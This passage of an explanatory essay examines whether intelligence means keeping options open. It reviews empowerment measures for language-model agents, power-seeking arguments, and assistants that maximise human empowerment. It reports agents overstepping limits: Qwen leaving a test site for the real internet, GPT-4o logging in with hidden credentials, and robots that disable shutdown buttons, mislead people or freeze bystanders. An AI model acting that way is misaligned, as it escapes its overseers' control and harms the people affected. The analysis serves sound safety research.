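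The main limitation is that the program was also trying to score points. Its designers included a setting that makes it ignore reward and seek only variety, and they say that in this mode it can keep a simulated plane flying almost indefinitely. But the Atari scores compare the normal program only with other people's programs. To measure what seeking variety contributed, we would need scores for the same program with the distance term removed, and again with the reward removed.

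Although *Fractal AI* was inspired by Wissner-Gross, its definition of intelligence includes reward. Under this definition, a search is intelligent to the extent that it spreads over possible futures in proportion to how rewarding they are, so options matter partly for their reward.

### Measuring options in language models

Researchers can also measure how much control each agent has, without changing the agent, and compare that with how well it does its tasks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this with language models that browse websites, use software tools and play simple games.

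The usual version of empowerment gives an expert and a novice the same score, so they use "effective empowerment", which is based on the agent's actual behaviour. It measures how much we can learn from the agent's choice of action about where it will be later, averaged over the situations it gets into. An agent that keeps going round in circles scores low even if it could have gone anywhere.

In the four-room example, suppose we repeatedly put an agent in the hall and ask it to go to room A, B or C, each equally often. The measure includes the agent's moves and where they lead, but not which room we asked for.

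| What the agent does in the hall | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the room we ask for | All | 1.58 |
| Picks one of the three doors at random | One in three | 1.58 |
| Always enters the next room along from the right one | None | 1.58 |
| Always enters room A | One in three | 0 |

The first three agents have equal control over where they go, but only one of them does what we ask. The fourth is as successful as the second but scores zero for control because its choice never varies.

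The measure distinguishes competent agents from aimless ones better in longer tasks. In a large building, an agent's first step helps us predict where it will be after fifty steps much more if it is heading for a particular room than if it is wandering at random. Song and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if rewards are spread evenly over all the places an agent might reach, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for its average reward.

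They first tested their estimates on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three rods. They could calculate the true values for both, and the estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the true values did. When they then removed the agents' instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grids and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and the agents collected less reward.

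The results on realistic tasks were more mixed. Song and colleagues ran four language models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and compared effective empowerment with a score that rewarded finishing tasks quickly. They measured the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. It was between 0.83 and 0.94 on a software-development site, a discussion forum and the administration pages of a shop. There was no relationship on the shop itself, possibly because the tasks there required reasoning about prices, which being able to reach every page didn't help with. Across all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

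On the forum, the model Qwen had high effective empowerment but did badly. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the imitation site and browsed the real internet. It had plenty of control over where it went, but that control didn't help with the task.

The measure failed in a different way on τ-bench, a test of customer service. Three versions of Qwen ranked as expected on airline tasks, with the largest scoring highest on both empowerment and reward. The order was reversed on retail tasks, where all three failed more than 90% of the time. The smaller versions kept making up invalid requests, each of which produced a different error message, and the measure counts this variety as a high degree of control.

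Counting how many different situations an agent visited worked even worse. Across the τ-bench tasks, one such count had a correlation of −0.71 with reward, compared with 0.71 for effective empowerment. This is good evidence that control is a better guide to ability than variety, as the faulty lift example would suggest. But both figures come from three sizes of one model, and the WebArena results come from four models that are now well behind the best, so we can't tell from either how reliable the measure would be for today's agents.

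Song and colleagues found a more convincing use for the measure when they hid the username and password for the shop's administration pages elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o, given a memory of its previous step, found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average. Invalid ones scored slightly below zero because of the estimation method, though true empowerment can't be negative. The researchers hadn't built in any assumption that passwords matter, so the measure could help people notice when an agent gains more access than they intended, even if they hadn't thought to look for that kind of access.

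### Correlation and definition

Even if the correlation had been perfect on every website, it wouldn't follow that intelligence is keeping options open. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet read better on average because they are older. A teacher with no better evidence could use shoe size as a rough guide to reading ability, but she would disregard it if she saw a child with small feet reading a difficult book.

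Song and colleagues treat empowerment in the same way. They check it against success at tasks, and when the two disagree, they look for a fault in the empowerment score. They never suggest that Qwen showed intelligence by straying onto the real internet. They recommend their measure as an addition to tests of success, and they point out that more options needn't mean more capability. In their example, one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

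A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Telling a model to reason before it acts may improve both its control and its success without one causing the other. To show that keeping options open makes agents more successful, researchers would have to change only how much an agent values options and see whether it achieves more. The simulated alchemists come close to this test, but the one that sought options also knew the rules.

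In some chess positions, we can work out exactly what each move does, so we don't need statistics. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on d8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and she has 37 legal moves.

The best one is to put her queen on g8, right next to the black king. The king can't take it because the knight protects it, so Black's only legal move is to take the queen with the rook. White has now lost her strongest piece and has 12 legal moves left. One of them is knight to f7, which is checkmate because the black king is trapped behind its own rook and pawns.

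Now suppose White instead moves a pawn to h3, giving her king more room. If Black takes the knight, White still has her queen and 33 legal moves, but she is a rook behind and will probably lose. The sacrifice is the better move under the goal-based definition because it wins by force, but the pawn move scores higher on a count of White's available moves, 33 to 12.

A defender of the option-based definition could count results instead of moves. After the sacrifice, White can still choose to win, whereas after the pawn move she probably can't, so the sacrifice keeps an important option open. This describes strong play better than counting moves does, but it doesn't explain why she then plays checkmate, which closes off every other result.

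Over thousands of games, players with more available moves may well win more often, and looking for moves that give her pieces more freedom is a reasonable rule of thumb for a beginner. A strong player uses it too, but she also recognises when to break it.

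## Would a more intelligent agent leave other agents' options open?

A chess player wants many moves for her own pieces and few for her opponent's, and checkmate leaves the opponent none. Some people still hope an intelligent agent would protect other agents' options as well as its own. In Edge, Wissner-Gross argues that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent", because destructive acts are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. If he is right, machines should become less destructive as they become more intelligent.

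He also expects freedom-seeking machines to have great empathy for people, since understanding our feelings would help them with goals that require our collaboration. But understanding people's feelings also helps con artists exploit them.

### From one agent's options to everyone's

An agent can do something irreversible without reducing its own options. In the four-room example, suppose a robot is in the hall, a woman is at the start, and each room has space for only one of them. The robot can permanently lock the door between the start and the hall. If it leaves the door open and the woman takes room A, the robot can reach only three places in one step, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58. If it locks the door, it can still reach all four places, but the woman can go only to room D.

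Wissner-Gross could reply that being able to lock the door is an option, and the robot loses that option once it locks the door. That gives the robot a reason to wait, but only until the woman is about to come in.

Wissner-Gross's own example of freedom-seeking machines also counts against him. He expects financial markets to attract them, because wealth is arguably a measure of freedom and markets tend to transfer it from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. The more intelligent trader gains freedom and the other loses it. He even suggests "intelligence taxes" to reduce the resulting inequality, which would hardly be necessary if intelligent agents didn't reduce other people's freedom.

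Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. It scored each position as a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights. The program improved greatly when he added a feature equal to the number of moves it had minus the number its opponent had. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it. Human players often had only one or two legal moves, and had to make bad ones.

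This feature can favour giving up options to restrict an opponent. A position with ten moves for the program and nine for its opponent scores 1, while a position with six moves for the program and one for its opponent scores 5.

Hibbard concludes that an agent trying to maximise any score will tend to increase its own options and reduce those of its competitors. He imagines a future AI that millions of people rely on for information. It could limit their choices just by not mentioning the ones it didn't want them to make.

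Othello suits this argument because one player can win only if the other loses. Hibbard accepts that cooperation is sometimes an agent's best strategy. He also points out that an agent will manipulate people only if doing so raises its score, so designers could in principle choose a score that penalises manipulation.

Turner's theorems about POWER concern agents with many possible goals, but he has also made a broader claim about harmful goals. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* states, "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned, roughly, if an agent that cared a great deal about the future could pursue it perfectly and still not do what we want. Even if the paperclip machine had nothing against people, it would leave them with less of whatever energy and materials it took.

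The conjecture allows for exceptions. A machine whose best policy is to do nothing may be useless, but it isn't dangerous. A machine whose goal is to hurt people could cause a catastrophe without seeking power as a means to some other end.

Giving every agent the goal of keeping its own options open wouldn't prevent these conflicts. Agents can compete because they want the same thing, as two candidates for the same job do.

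The conjecture is unproven, and it concerns optimal policies, which trained systems may not follow. Thorstad also raises five challenges to theorems about power-seeking, including Turner's. But even if the conjecture is false, Wissner-Gross's inference fails if some highly intelligent agents can gain options by taking them from others, as the robot in the hall can.

### When others are worth leaving free

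A better argument for restraint is that even a very advanced machine may be unable to predict which discoveries or abilities will matter to it in a thousand years. Other agents try things it would never have thought of, so by destroying or controlling them it could lose something valuable without ever finding out. It would therefore have a selfish reason to preserve a variety of independent agents.

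How good a reason this is depends on what the agent already has. Suppose a robot can stay in a room worth *r* to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman is exploring and will find one new room, which is equally likely to have any value on that scale. If the new room is better, the robot can move there. On average, her exploration is worth this much to the robot:

(1 − *r*)² ÷ 2

If the robot's present room is worth 0.5, her exploration is worth 0.125 to the robot. If the room is worth 0.9, her exploration is worth only 0.005. If she uses resources worth 0.05 to the robot, it gains by leaving her free to explore in the first case but not in the second. A more capable agent will often have found a better room already, so it may have less reason to leave her free to explore.

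But the real world may not have a maximum value. An agent that suspects there are far better things to discover has more reason to let people keep looking, even if it is already doing well.

An agent can also preserve options for itself without leaving them to anyone else. A seed bank lets botanists grow a rare plant again, but it doesn't protect the meadow where the plant grew. Similarly, a machine that valued human inventiveness might decide that it needed to keep only a few thousand people.

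The argument from uncertainty also requires a way to compare the futures an action opens with those it closes. No one has solved this problem for a whole society. Counting species or languages would give a rough measure, but a machine could keep the count high while taking away most of what people care about.

*what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses examples from nature to argue for restraint. People could wipe out bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which the wolves don't attack. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to find. The essay suggests that an advanced machine might keep people around in case they become useful, "purely as a means of maintaining optionality". Even if people got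 in its way, avoiding them might be safer than fighting them, because desperate opponents can do a lot of damage.

The essay also argues that greater capability wouldn't make catastrophe more likely, since it would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction. This doesn't follow, because greater capability can also weaken both of the motives for restraint that the essay relies on. If farmers had a cheap machine that pollinated crops, they would have less reason to protect bees, and an agent has less reason to avoid a fight if its opponents can't hurt it. The essay accepts that indifference can be destructive, as when people clear a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals in it.

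Even successful cooperation may leave the weaker side with few options. For example, a beekeeper decides where her bees live. The essay accepts that a machine might "farm" people, and compares this to keeping Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. But a cat that can never leave a flat still has very few options, even if it is well fed.

Self-interest therefore protects other agents' freedom best when they can retaliate, or when they provide something that the agent can't get more easily in another way and that they can provide only if they are free. It offers the least protection against a machine that is far more capable than everyone else.

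Wissner-Gross has one argument that doesn't depend on people being useful. He suggests that even a selfish machine should treat people well, because doing so would make it more likely that the machine lives in a universe where higher intelligences treat it well. The machine's kindness would be evidence that powerful agents tend to be kind, though it wouldn't cause the higher intelligences to be kind. The argument could persuade only a machine that thinks higher intelligences may exist and that they make decisions much as it does.

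### Making human options the goal

In the same essay, Wissner-Gross proposes that, for safety, designers should consider making machines maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own. There would be little need to give them this goal if intelligence alone made machines protect our freedom.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested a version of this idea. Assistants usually try to work out what a person wants and then help her get it, which can go badly if they guess wrong. Du and colleagues instead added the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

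reward = ordinary reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

The number *c* sets how much her empowerment counts. If heavy objects block a corridor, for example, such an assistant should clear a path rather than carry her to wherever it thinks she wants to go.

In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person on a grid was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. The researchers ran 100 trials with goals in random places and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average number of steps in the table leaves out failed trials.

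| How the assistant chose what to do | Success, person in corner | Success, person in centre | Average steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every space as a possible goal | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on top of the real one. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, so neither made progress. The assistant that raised empowerment never got stuck like this, but it was slower. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing is better when the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one.

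They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two computer copilots, which could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Both copilots earned reward for landing in the right place, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot. Players also said that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it too, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

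Real empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the bonus measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. This measure could also reward variation caused by random disturbances that the player can't control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. This is the same problem as waiting in the hall forever, except that the machine is keeping someone else's options open against her wishes. The two copilots used the same learning method and differed only in their rewards, so their results are evidence about which reward helps players and give no reason to call one copilot more intelligent than the other.

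Later researchers have looked for easier ways to calculate how much choice a person has. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the number of choices available to another agent, using only the states that agent could reach and not its actions. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), Myers and colleagues estimated empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a program to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones.

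### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham replace empowerment with a measure based on possible goals, like the one Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used. They square a person's chance of achieving each goal before adding up the squares, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that could lead to four different outcomes in all scores 0.

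Their measure also allows for human error. Suppose a diner is nine times as likely to order the dish she wants as any other particular dish on the menu. A longer menu includes more of the dishes she might want, but makes a mistake more likely:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance she orders the one she wants | Her power in bits | Her empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.3 | 3.0 |
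| 100 | 8% | −0.5 | 6.6 |

A machine that maximised her empowerment would keep adding dishes. One that maximised her power would stop at eight.

A machine that serves several people also needs a rule for weighing one person's options against another's. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested settings, it gives each person a penalty of 1 divided by the number of goals she can reliably achieve, and tries to keep the total low. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reducing one of them to a single option would raise her penalty to 1, so the total would be above 1 however many options the other person gained, and the machine would avoid making that trade.

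This protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have two options each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the machine reduces one of them to a single option but gives the others five each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so it would do this.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a general limit. Taking away one person's last choice can never be worthwhile if the number of other people who gain is at most

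2^ξ − 1

Here ξ (xi) sets how strongly the machine avoids inequality. A value of 1 protects her against gains to one other person, a value of 10 against gains to 1,023, and a value of about 33 against gains to everyone else on Earth. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value, so designers would have to make a moral decision about how much one person's freedom should count against everyone else's.

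In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door that only a robot could open, and the robot didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment had only one person, so it couldn't test the rule for weighing people's options against each other.

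Heitzig and Potham also work out how such a robot might behave in simple situations. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot may ask her to confirm an order before obeying it. If she has buttons to pause or destroy the robot, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive her of its help. If its help makes a big enough difference to what she can do, it may disable the pause button too, so a robot designed to preserve human options could take away the option of switching it off.

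The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more of their possible goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power by the paper's measure. That is not very reassuring, because they also warn that the measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power, which is why they don't want the robot to maximise it as hard as it can.

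To stop people from becoming too dependent on the robot, they suggest making it plan for a small chance that it will turn into an agent that *minimises* human power. Such an agent could know as much and plan as well as the original robot and differ only in its goal, so preserving people's options can't be what makes either agent intelligent.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps only one person. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They measured effective empowerment over three moves, and counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less of it than with an assistant that acted at random.

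They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table shows how often the bystander was worse off:

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
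| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants was trying to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards his goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. When assistants could freeze him for three moves, those that inferred the user's goal froze him repeatedly if he moved while she was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated his movements as interference. The assistants that increased empowerment already assumed he would move at random, so they had less reason to stop him.

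Whether extra ability made assistants more harmful depended on their goal. With the empowerment objective, assistants that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that could move only adjacent boxes. With goal inference, assistants disempowered him much more when they could freeze him.

In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it would never help the user. This counts as disempowerment because the assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Yet the bystander was no worse off than when he started. Whether the assistant harmed him or merely failed to help depends on what we think it owed him.

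Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally, and they point out that there is no correct answer to who should come first.
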